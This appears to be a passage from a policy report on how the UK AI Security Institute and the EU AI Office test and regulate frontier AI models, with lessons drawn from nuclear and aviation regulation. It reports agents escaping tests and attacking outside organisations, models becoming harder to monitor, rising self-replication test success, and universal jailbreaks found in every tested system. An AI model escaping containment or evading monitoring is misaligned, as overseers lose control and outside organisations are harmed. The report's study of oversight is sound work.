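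The same practice suits tests of open-weight models, since any government can download the model and repeat them. It works poorly for secret models. Monitors need the host's permission to get near one, because a model running in a data centre produces no signal comparable to the shock waves that a large underground explosion sends across borders. The transcript of a dangerous-capability test may also include the knowledge that the treaty is meant to restrict, whereas a seismic reading does not reveal how to build a bomb. Findings can also go out of date within weeks, because the host can train the model further after the inspectors leave.

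Rivals could begin by sharing safety warnings, which is much less ambitious than verification because the recipient doesn't have to trust a score or inspect a site. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up AISI, told CEPA that he could imagine sharing warnings with China about catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. A warning could still give away an advantage, since the rival would learn that such a model exists and perhaps who made it.

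### Britain's offer and the G20 standards

In late 2026 Britain tried to use AISI's reputation to gain diplomatic influence. On 9 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham joined an online meeting called by President Macron of France, where governments and seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed independent assessments of AI models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that non-sensitive results would go into a public directory, and that Burnham proposed using AISI's expertise. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk but stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways.

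Burnham went further on 30 November, when he told a committee of MPs about "opening up the capabilities and expertise" of AISI to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four aims: humans can understand and stop AI systems, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and AI benefits the public. AISI was to publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami in December, but had not done so by 1 December. Burnham hopes for agreement at the Manchester summit, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to 27 and 28 November 2027.

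Downing Street did not explain what other countries would get. AISI can easily offer training, advice and its testing software, which it already publishes. It could also test an open-weight model on another government's behalf. It can't pass on the unreleased models that American developers lend it, and if partners expected early results on them, the offer could put AISI's access to them at risk. The offer is probably most useful to countries such as Germany that are setting up an institute and could avoid several years of trial and error.

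The standards face similar limits. AISI can draft common definitions and test methods fairly quickly, since the network has already agreed some guidance. Setting the capability level at which governments must act is a political decision, and states would then want to know who would check compliance. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) describes a firmer proposal, made in October by scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The body would set rules for containing models that can carry out cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents, which would eventually become public. Burnham's plan also calls for incident reporting, but Downing Street announced no new body to receive the reports.

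The compact would cover most of the leading developers only if both superpowers agreed. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) takes the same view of Britain's chances. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting, says that the American government resists international regulation and that British officials expect little progress in Miami, so they plan private talks over the following year instead. One person familiar with the discussions suggested building something close to a coalition of the willing.

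Such a coalition could adopt common tests without the United States or China, but most of the models it tested would come from outside the coalition. An advantage of the G20 is that China is a member, so Chinese officials could help shape standards that the network has so far written without them. Singapore, which did much of the work on the second and third joint tests, is not a G20 member and would need an invitation.

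## Public warnings and ministers' assurances in Britain

AISI also has to report its findings to British ministers and the public. On 29 November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about AI systems that help to build their successors. Burnham asked AISI to publish their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day, when he told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. Ministers had often cited AISI's work as a reason for confidence, but the letter supported that confidence less than their speeches had implied.

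### The letter to Burnham

The letter is mainly about recursive self-improvement. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, defines this as the full automation of AI research, so that AI builds more capable AI without human intervention. The directors wrote that the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They believed that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but said they "remain highly uncertain".

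They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" that these will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a German news summary, adds that no known method can fully ensure that a model acts as its developer intends.

Inc. Russia, a business site that summarised the letter, gives some of the evidence behind it. In August, Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher was directing agents that did almost six eight-hour days of work per day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. These are mostly the companies' own estimates, and they measure how much work AI does, not how quickly models improve. Twelve times as much agent work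 might speed up progress only slightly if computing power is short or people still have to interpret ambiguous results. The directors acknowledged both obstacles.

Partial automation is also risky. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and any mistakes these systems miss could affect the next model. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them, so officials and outside researchers may learn late what AI can do.

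### How Burnham used it

In September, when MPs asked about a researcher's warning that AI could end the human species, Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. He went much further in November, when he read the directors' conclusion to the Liaison Committee, including the words about uncertainty, and added that it was not "all doom". He announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and used the warning to argue for an international agreement at the G20.

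The 10 Downing Street press release was less careful. It kept some hedging ("could be approaching") but left out both the directors' statement that they were highly uncertain and their finding about safety techniques. The second omission matters more because that finding undercuts official reassurance most directly.

Burnham also combined two different risks. He cited an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently carried out with AI tools, that had forced services offline the week before. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These attacks are good evidence that criminals are using AI, but they are little help in judging whether AI will soon build its own successors.

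Compliance with the government's requests to developers was voluntary. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, while AISI planned to draft voluntary standards for monitoring models and automated research. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reported that, on the day he spoke, Anthropic's chief executive said the company would delay the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety. Britain had no power to require the delay.

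### Ministers' promises and AISI's refusal to certify

Ministers have usually described AISI's work in more reassuring terms. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said protecting people meant working with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked how the government was coordinating its preparations for a loss of control over AI. Narayan's written answer in March cited AISI's research, which could inform a response plan but is not itself a plan.

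Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, called the public's safety a "non-negotiable priority" and compared the present with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He said earlier factory laws had achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. AISI, by contrast, has more than a hundred technical experts but no legal power to enter a laboratory or stop a release.

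The AI Security Institute (AISI) itself refuses to certify any model as safe, as its founding document and its 2024 joint reports with the American institute made clear. Its *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes its role as "surfacing potential risks before they reach the public", which commits it to searching for risks without guaranteeing the result.

Narayan's claim about fixing vulnerabilities, taken literally, is compatible with this refusal. AISI can find a flaw, and the developer can fix it before release, without anyone knowing whether the model is safe overall. But people are likely to take the claim as a broader assurance, especially when they don't know which models AISI has tested or whether the fixes worked. Testing before release also gives little protection against a model that its developer is already using internally.

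### One report, two headlines

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public analysis of trends from two years of testing. The report supported both Computer Weekly's headline, *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, and Transformer's, *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

The findings about safeguards could support either headline. AISI's testers once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request. Several model generations later, they needed several hours. That improvement probably deters people who would give up after a few attempts. But the testers found such a jailbreak in every system they examined, so a determined group might still succeed within a couple of days. AISI also found less progress in protecting open-weight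 models, whose abilities were catching up with those of closed ones.

The value of a safeguard also depends on what the model could help someone do without it. Non-experts using AI were almost five times more likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus than those using only the internet. A model that takes hours to jailbreak could therefore be more dangerous than an older one that took minutes, if its answers are much more useful.

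Success on AISI's tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI added that models would currently be unlikely to succeed in real conditions and that it had no evidence of any model trying spontaneously. Readers need both the figures and the caveat to see the trend without becoming too worried.

Some of the findings also went out of date quickly. In December 2025, AISI reported that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen below five months, which implies growth of at least 5.3-fold a year. An assurance based on the December figure would have been too optimistic by February.

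### Why silence is reassuring only if bad news gets out

AISI doesn't publish results for everything it tests, so the public often has to interpret its silence. How much people can infer from that silence depends on how readily AISI publishes bad results.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that an institute tests them all with a test that is never wrong. If it publishes 90% of its bad results, the public hears about 18 of the dangerous models. The other two are among the 82 models it hears nothing about, so silence lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 2 ÷ 82, or about 2.4%. If the institute publishes only 10% of its bad results, 18 dangerous models are among the 98 the public hears nothing about, and the chance is still about 18.4%.

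| Invented case | Dangerous models the public does not hear about | Chance that a silent model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes 90% of bad results | 2 of 20 | 2.4% |
| Publishes 50% | 10 of 20 | 11.1% |
| Publishes 10% | 18 of 20 | 18.4% |
| Publishes 90%, but tests only 60% of models | 9.2 of 20 | 10.3% |
| Publishes 90%, but the test detects only 70% of dangerous models | 7.4 of 20 | 8.5% |

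The institute runs the same perfect test in the first three rows. A government that suppresses bad results therefore removes most of the reassurance that testing would otherwise give, even if the testing is excellent.

The public also has to know how often the institute publishes bad news. Suppose that people think a 90% publication rate and a 10% rate are equally likely. On average they expect to hear half of the bad news, so if the institute says nothing, they should put the probability of danger at 11.1%, even if the true publication rate is 90%. To get the full benefit of its candour, the institute has to show that it publishes unwelcome results.

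The fourth row is close to Britain's situation in late 2026, when the government would not say which new models AISI had received. The last row shows why AISI won't certify models. Even if AISI published every bad result, a test that missed 30% of dangerous models would leave about a 7% chance that a model with no published bad result was dangerous.

### Who decides what AISI publishes

It isn't publicly clear who has the final say over the AI Security Institute's reports. The institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. As part of a ministry, it has no legal independence that would prevent a minister from delaying or softening a report. Ministers also speak for it in Parliament. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, science secretary Peter Kyle promised in *Letter AI Security Institute* to personally keep both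 Houses informed about its work.

The renaming showed how far ministers can set AISI's agenda. They announced that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* relayed Politico's finding that AISI's website had also replaced "public accountability" with keeping the public "safe and secure" as a reason for evaluating models. A government can claim to be keeping people safe without letting the public check the work, which accountability would require. Transformer thought the renaming was mostly an attempt to please President Trump, though it welcomed the sharper focus on catastrophic risks.

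The same ministry wants companies to build and use AI in Britain. The AI Security Institute's introduction to its Trends Report presents AI as central to the government's plan for economic growth, and says serious risks must be addressed "to build public trust and ensure safe adoption". Trust is a reasonable aim if the systems deserve it, but a ministry that wants adoption may want the public to trust them even if they don't.

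Some people have had both jobs. Jade Leung was AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser until the end of September 2026, when she gave up both full-time posts for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Narayan thanked her for building AISI and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas Britain has set aside for data centres. Her two roles let her take AISI's findings directly to the prime minister, but they also made her partly responsible for both attracting AI companies and examining their products.

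The timing of a publication is easier to observe than its approval. Burnham chose when the November letter came out, and the public might never have learned of it if he had not asked for its publication. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that he received the results of AISI's latest hacking test before his Monday statement, while AISI published them on Tuesday. Ministers need early warning, and a day's delay did no obvious harm. A longer delay, for instance until after a trade deal or an investment summit, would be harder to defend.

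AISI's staff have the ordinary protections of civil servants. The Civil Service Code lets them report an improper instruction to officials outside their chain of command and then to the independent Civil Service Commission. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects some whistleblowers, but not if the disclosure itself is a crime, as it can be under the Official Secrets Act. The code also forbids staff from releasing official information without authority. These rules do much less for an employee who thinks a true and important finding should be published than for one whose manager orders a false statement.

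### Evidence of plain speaking, and reasons for doubt

AISI has said many uncomfortable things in public. It reported its own failed test in August 2026, and it publishes criticism of named developers. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* reports that in January a peer quoted AISI's warning of a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" and, in the same exchange, praised Britain's record on AI investment. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Leung, even while advising the prime minister, told a reporter that the speed of the technology compared with governments kept her up at night.

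The hacking results of 1 December are another example. AISI had spent five months building "Zero Energy", a simulated company network that was its hardest test yet, and expected to use it for months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 worth of computing. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI wrote, "It was solved the first time we used it," and called the result "a floor, not a ceiling". The test had no human defenders and the models ran without their usual safeguards. OpenAI replied that the version on sale had stricter protections. Still, an institute mainly concerned with looking in control would hardly have publicised that its hardest test had failed to challenge a model already on the market.

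But bad news about AI suited Burnham that week. He had made AI the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency, and the Budget had just added £500 million to a package that included frontier testing and cyber defence. AISI gains influence and probably money when ministers are worried, so its candour in November is weaker evidence of independence than it first appears. The directors' caveats make deliberate exaggeration less likely.

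AISI staff who might later want to work for an AI developer also have some reason to avoid offending the companies they test. In a letter released by the UK Parliament, the chair of the Commons science committee raised concerns about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, taking a global lobbying role. His move is not evidence that anyone at AISI has softened a finding.

A better test would be a finding that embarrassed ministers themselves. The government has a partnership with Google DeepMind to give British scientists access to the company's models and make public services more efficient. AISI also has its own research agreement with the company. If AISI found a serious flaw in a DeepMind model that departments were about to adopt, the government would lose money and goodwill if the finding were published promptly. No such case is publicly known.

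## The EU AI Office: testing backed by legal powers

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), can both test general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks) and enforce the law that binds their developers. On paper, it needs developers' goodwill much less than AISI does.

That law is the AI Act. Its duties for developers took effect on 2 August 2025, and the power to enforce them followed a year later. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists duties for all developers, such as documenting their models and summarising their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also deal with "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others have signed a voluntary Code of Practice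 that gives them one way to meet these duties.

### The powers in the Act

The European Commission's online edition of the Act sets out the Commission's powers over these models in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for the documents the Act requires it to keep, or for any other information needed to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

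Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of member states. It can do so to check compliance when the developer's answers were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The AI Office needs one of these legal grounds, whereas AISI can test any model that a developer agrees to give it access to. The Act doesn't make a government test a routine step before release.

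Once the Office has a legal ground for testing, it can demand far more than AISI gets. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, covers access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it. The European Commission can ask for all the access the developer's own employees have, and more if the evaluation requires it. The developer may not impose limits that materially impede the test, and the Commission can make it switch off any logging of what the testers do. AISI had to negotiate for tests without logging and never got model weights.

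The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had any contracts with one, looking back at least 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, which is sensible because many people who know how to test these models learned by working for developers. The developer can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if it later has serious doubts about the expert's independence.

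Under Article 93, the Commission can "request" that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that refuses. A request to reduce a systemic risk requires an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but oddly, a request to withdraw the model, usually a harsher step, only has to be necessary and appropriate. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to competition law, where companies can settle a case without a formal finding against them.

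The implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before formal proceedings start if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. This power is the nearest European equivalent to the American order against Fable 5. However, the two articles that the regulation cites as its legal basis don't mention emergency measures, so a developer might challenge such an order in court.

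These powers do not amount to a licensing system. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain wants the EU to require authorisation before the most capable general-purpose models go on sale. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, notes that the Act already requires a check before sale for AI systems in high-risk uses such as employment. The Code of Practice has a weaker requirement, a risk assessment that the developer carries out itself. According to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, signatories must finish this assessment two weeks before putting a model on the EU market, and may proceed only if the risk is acceptable.

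Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million. Lawfare estimates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, would exceed €9 billion. The official text also applies the 3% ceiling to refusing information or access, although Lawfare gives a ceiling of 1% for those breaches. The calculation uses the previous year's turnover, which favours fast-growing companies. If a developer's turnover rose from €10 billion to €30 billion in a year, the largest possible fine would be €300 million, or 1% of its current turnover. Developers get at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

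The confidentiality rules protect developers quite well. In fining cases, the Commission must keep business secrets private unless it finds an overriding interest in disclosure, and it must give the developer a week to object. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the whole file, but its employees see only a redacted version. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to publish evaluation results, so the Office could tell the public less about a model than AISI does, even if it learns more.

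### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of getting its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, dates them to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so Mätzler's date seems more likely.

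Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One was for information about security, outside evaluations and how models are monitored after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the Office.

Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which leaves a little doubt about whether they were binding. Mondaq explains that, for some AI systems, a company need not answer a "simple" request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. For models, however, Article 91 requires the developer to supply the requested information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. The Commission probably sent the August requests under Article 91, which would make them binding.

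By 9 November all the companies had replied to the August questions on safety, and the Office was analysing their answers, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 6 November it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about agents that had escaped from tests and attacked outside organisations. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

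The Commission is preparing to run its own tests. In September it said it was building secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It evidently finds the developers' help useful even though it has legal powers.

| Power | Legal basis | Main condition | Publicly known use by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
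| Request information | Article 91 | The Commission needs it to check compliance | Requests in August and on 6 November |
| Evaluate a model | Article 92 | Insufficient answers, or a systemic risk to investigate | None |
| Request that a developer reduce a systemic risk | Article 93 | An evaluation has raised serious concern | None |
| Request that it restrict or withdraw a model | Article 93 | Necessary and appropriate | None |
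| Block a model in an emergency | Implementing regulation | Urgent risk and an apparent breach | None |
| Fine a developer | Article 101 | An intentional or negligent breach | None |

The Commission may have started an evaluation without announcing it. But an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarised on 24 November, urged the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The signatories evidently didn't think it had taken any of these steps.

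### The search for access to Mythos

European officials had spent the spring trying to get access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which AISI tested before its limited release in April. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that, of eight national cybersecurity agencies whose officials spoke to Politico, only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic about the model, and even that agency had not been able to test it. The AI Office was already in contact with Anthropic under the Code of Practice, but Politico got no answer when it asked whether the Office had received Mythos.

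On 11 May, OpenAI confirmed that it would give the EU access to its hacking model GPT-5.5-Cyber. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said OpenAI had made the offer proactively. According to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană cere acces la Inteligenţa Artificială avansată*, he added that four or five meetings with Anthropic had been useful but had not led to access.

On 1 June the Commission welcomed progress towards giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Anthropic's Mythos model. According to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, an ENISA spokesperson said that Anthropic had offered the model but that they were still settling the conditions. One open question was how much access Anthropic would have to European computer systems while ENISA used the model.

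The EU also needed American approval, and US officials had at first opposed giving the model to any foreign government, according to StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat*, which relays CNBC. Eleven days after the Commission's announcement, the Commerce Department's export order cut off foreigners' access to the newer Mythos 5. ENISA got that model in September, three months after Anthropic's selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). By then Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5.1.

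The Commission couldn't yet compel anyone in the spring, so compulsion can't have failed then. But the September access doesn't show that compulsion works. Although it came less than six weeks after enforcement began, the talks had started months earlier and Washington had lifted its controls at the end of June.

Expertise probably explains some of Britain's advantage. The Decoder argues that Europe lacked a body able to work with developers at AISI's technical level. The AI Office had more than 125 staff, but low pay and slow hiring had made it hard to attract specialists. Farrell adds that its technical specialists are on contracts renewed yearly, for at most six years. In April the post of lead scientific adviser was still empty, although applications had opened in late 2024. By August the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, according to Verdict's *EC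 begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

### Models that Europeans can't buy

Even with its new powers, the AI Office might not be able to demand access to a model like Mythos Preview. Laura Caroli, who helped to draft the Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released the model on the EU market. CMS was less sure, noting that the Act can also apply when people in the EU use an AI system's output. But that wording concerns AI systems and may not cover the models they are built on.

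Farrell thinks the Act applies more broadly. Its preamble refers to risks "along the entire lifecycle of the model", and he argues that it applies from the earliest stage of training if the developer plans a European launch. That would cover most commercial models, though a developer could say it had no plan to launch in Europe. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites lawyers who argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Office's authority. If they are right, the Office may have little power over a developer whose unreleased model escapes from a test, even if the model breaks into a European company.

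The Office might also be able to reach an unreleased model through its internal use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer also places a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and offering that system to others. The exception for purely internal uses doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The Decoder adds that, under EU guidelines, even internal use counts if it is essential to a product or service in the EU. So if Anthropic relied on an unreleased model to run a service sold to Europeans, the Office could argue that the Act applied. This argument is plausible, but the model could be out of date by the time a court settled it.

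The Code of Practice fills only part of the gap. Regnier said in April that signatories had to assess and reduce the risks of a service "whether or not it is offered in Europe", according to GMT8 Press. That rule requires the developer to do its own assessment, but it doesn't obviously entitle the Office to test the model.

The Office's legal position is strongest for models on general sale and weakest for models that a developer keeps to itself or shares only with chosen partners abroad. Those restricted models often have the most dangerous hacking abilities. A large developer would lose a lot by leaving Europe, but it can keep one model out and still sell its others there. The EU now depends less on developers' goodwill for some models, but it still depends on Washington, since European law couldn't have cancelled the American export order in June.

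### Do developers tell an enforcer less?

A common argument for the British arrangement is that developers are more open with a tester that can't punish them. The EU's rules give developers some reason to be cautious. A developer's comments in an informal talk can prompt a formal request. If a developer voluntarily supplies documents for a fining case, the implementing regulation treats it as having agreed to let the Commission show them to others entitled to see the file. The fines for misleading answers encourage accuracy, but they also encourage developers to have lawyers write their replies and to volunteer nothing.

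Enforcement can also make silence riskier, but a developer may still keep quiet if it expects to lose less that way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer finds a flaw nobody has asked about. If it tells the Office, it faces a 30% chance of a penalty of 100, for an expected loss of 30. If it keeps quiet, it faces a 10% chance that the Office finds out and imposes a penalty of 200, for an expected loss of 20.

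The developer would do better to report the flaw if the chance of discovery rose above 30 ÷ 200, or 15%, or if the Office cut the penalty for volunteered flaws below 20 ÷ 0.3, or about 67. The Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers and is preparing its own tests, both of which make discovery more likely. Article 101 also requires the Commission to consider a developer's commitments when it sets a fine, which modestly rewards cooperation. A developer has less to fear from reporting a flaw to AISI, but it also faces no legal penalty for hiding one.

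The best evidence for the claim comes from the inquiries into escaped agents. Constantin, relaying Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Office judged them insufficient. In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the Act, said companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission still lacked a full picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

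But Virkkunen also suggested that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, so some of the gaps may reflect poor monitoring by the developers. No law can make a company report an incident it hasn't noticed, though a legal duty to monitor might lead it to notice more.

OpenAI's offer of GPT-5.5-Cyber is evidence against the claim, because OpenAI made it less than three months before the Commission could start fining developers. The prospect of enforcement didn't make the company withhold the model. Anthropic faced the same law and took much longer, which suggests that each company's strategy and its relations with Washington mattered too. Anthropic may have chosen ENISA because the agency doesn't enforce the rules on models, but ENISA is also a suitable recipient for a hacking model, and the Commission itself had expected the agency to receive it.

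Voluntary access doesn't guarantee candour either, as AISI found with the missing models of 2024 and with Mythos 5.1. A fair comparison would look at what one developer told AISI and the AI Office about the same incident, but neither body routinely publishes what developers tell it privately.

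## Dividing the jobs: precedents and current proposals

The EU put testing and enforcement in one office. In November 2026 a committee of British MPs proposed separating them, and several American proposals would change who tests models or who supervises the testers. The United States has faced similar choices over nuclear power and aviation, and has half a century of experience with the results.

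### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission already ran the country's nuclear weapons programme when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The act also gave it the jobs of encouraging companies to build nuclear power stations and protecting the public from their hazards. Samuel Walker and Thomas Wellock, in the official history *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*, judge that its roles were in many ways inseparable but incompatible. In their view, the commission gradually lost the public's trust on safety because it put weapons and promotion first.

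The commission tried separating regulation from promotion internally before Congress broke it up. In 1961 it moved the regulatory staff out from under the general manager, who ran the promotional programmes, and had them report directly to the commissioners. It later moved them to separate offices. But the same commissioners still headed both sides, and the regulators still relied on the reactor development division for safety research.

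That became a serious problem over emergency cooling. If a large pipe broke, a backup system had to flood the reactor core with water before the fuel melted. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the water never reached the core. The commission issued interim safety rules anyway. At public hearings that began in January 1972 and lasted more than a year, experts from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the rules were adequate. Critics could therefore point out that the people who wanted reactors built controlled the research that regulators needed, which was a more specific problem than a general bias towards industry.

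In the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress abolished the commission. It gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and most of the commission's other work to an energy research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Congress also gave the NRC its own research office and required the energy agency to do research for the NRC on request, at the NRC's expense. The national laboratories could then work for both agencies, with the NRC choosing the questions for its own research.

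The split gave the regulator control of its own evidence but did less to change its habits, because the NRC inherited the old commission's staff and rules. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. An Ohio reactor had gone through the early stages of a similar accident 18 months before, but operators elsewhere had not received an adequate warning. The presidential commission that investigated, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the NRC had kept some of the old commission's promotional attitude and had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

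Congress has since moved back a little towards promotion. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, it told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear technology.

### Investigators and regulators in aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. Both were originally part of the Department of Transportation. An investigator may have to conclude that the regulator's rules or inspectors helped cause a crash, which is awkward if the investigator and the regulator answer to the same secretary. Congress moved the board out of the department in the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, reasoning that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent from any other department, bureau, commission, or agency".

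The NTSB can demand evidence and publishes its findings, but it can't write a rule or ground an aircraft. The transportation secretary has 90 days to reply in writing to its recommendations. The regulator can refuse a recommendation but must do so openly. Congress also barred people from using the board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less to fear from a frank investigation. The board's staff is small, so it borrows engineers from the airlines and manufacturers it investigates. It depends on industry expertise much as AISI does, but it has a legal right to the evidence.

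The FAA separated the job of punishing mistakes from the job of collecting voluntary reports of them. It began inviting pilots and controllers to report their own errors in 1975, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA began receiving the reports instead, and it removes the names and passes on the lessons. The FAA agreed not to use the reports for enforcement, except for accidents or crimes, and it waives penalties for many unintentional violations reported within ten days. A similar arrangement could work for near misses with AI agents, which a regulator would otherwise struggle to learn about.

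The FAA's founding law of 1958 required it to promote civil aviation as well as make it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing 110 people, and critics argued that the FAA had been too lenient with a fast-growing airline. That October Congress removed the promotional mandate. The legislators who settled the final text said they wanted to address a public perception and did not expect the FAA's organisation or functions to change. The law still requires the FAA to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics".

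American airlines later went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash. The amendment probably deserves little of the credit, since its authors expected it to change so little. It also did not end the FAA's dependence on manufacturers' expertise. The agency let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, which crashed twice in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators for a House committee concluded in 2020 that this delegation had created conflicts of interest and weakened the FAA's oversight.

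### Rewarding the job that is easiest to measure

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described a different reason to separate jobs in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They considered a worker with several tasks whose employer can't observe effort, only measurements of it that are partly affected by luck.

For a single task, a simple version of their model gives the best bonus rate as

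α = 1 / (1 + r c σ<sup>2</sup>)

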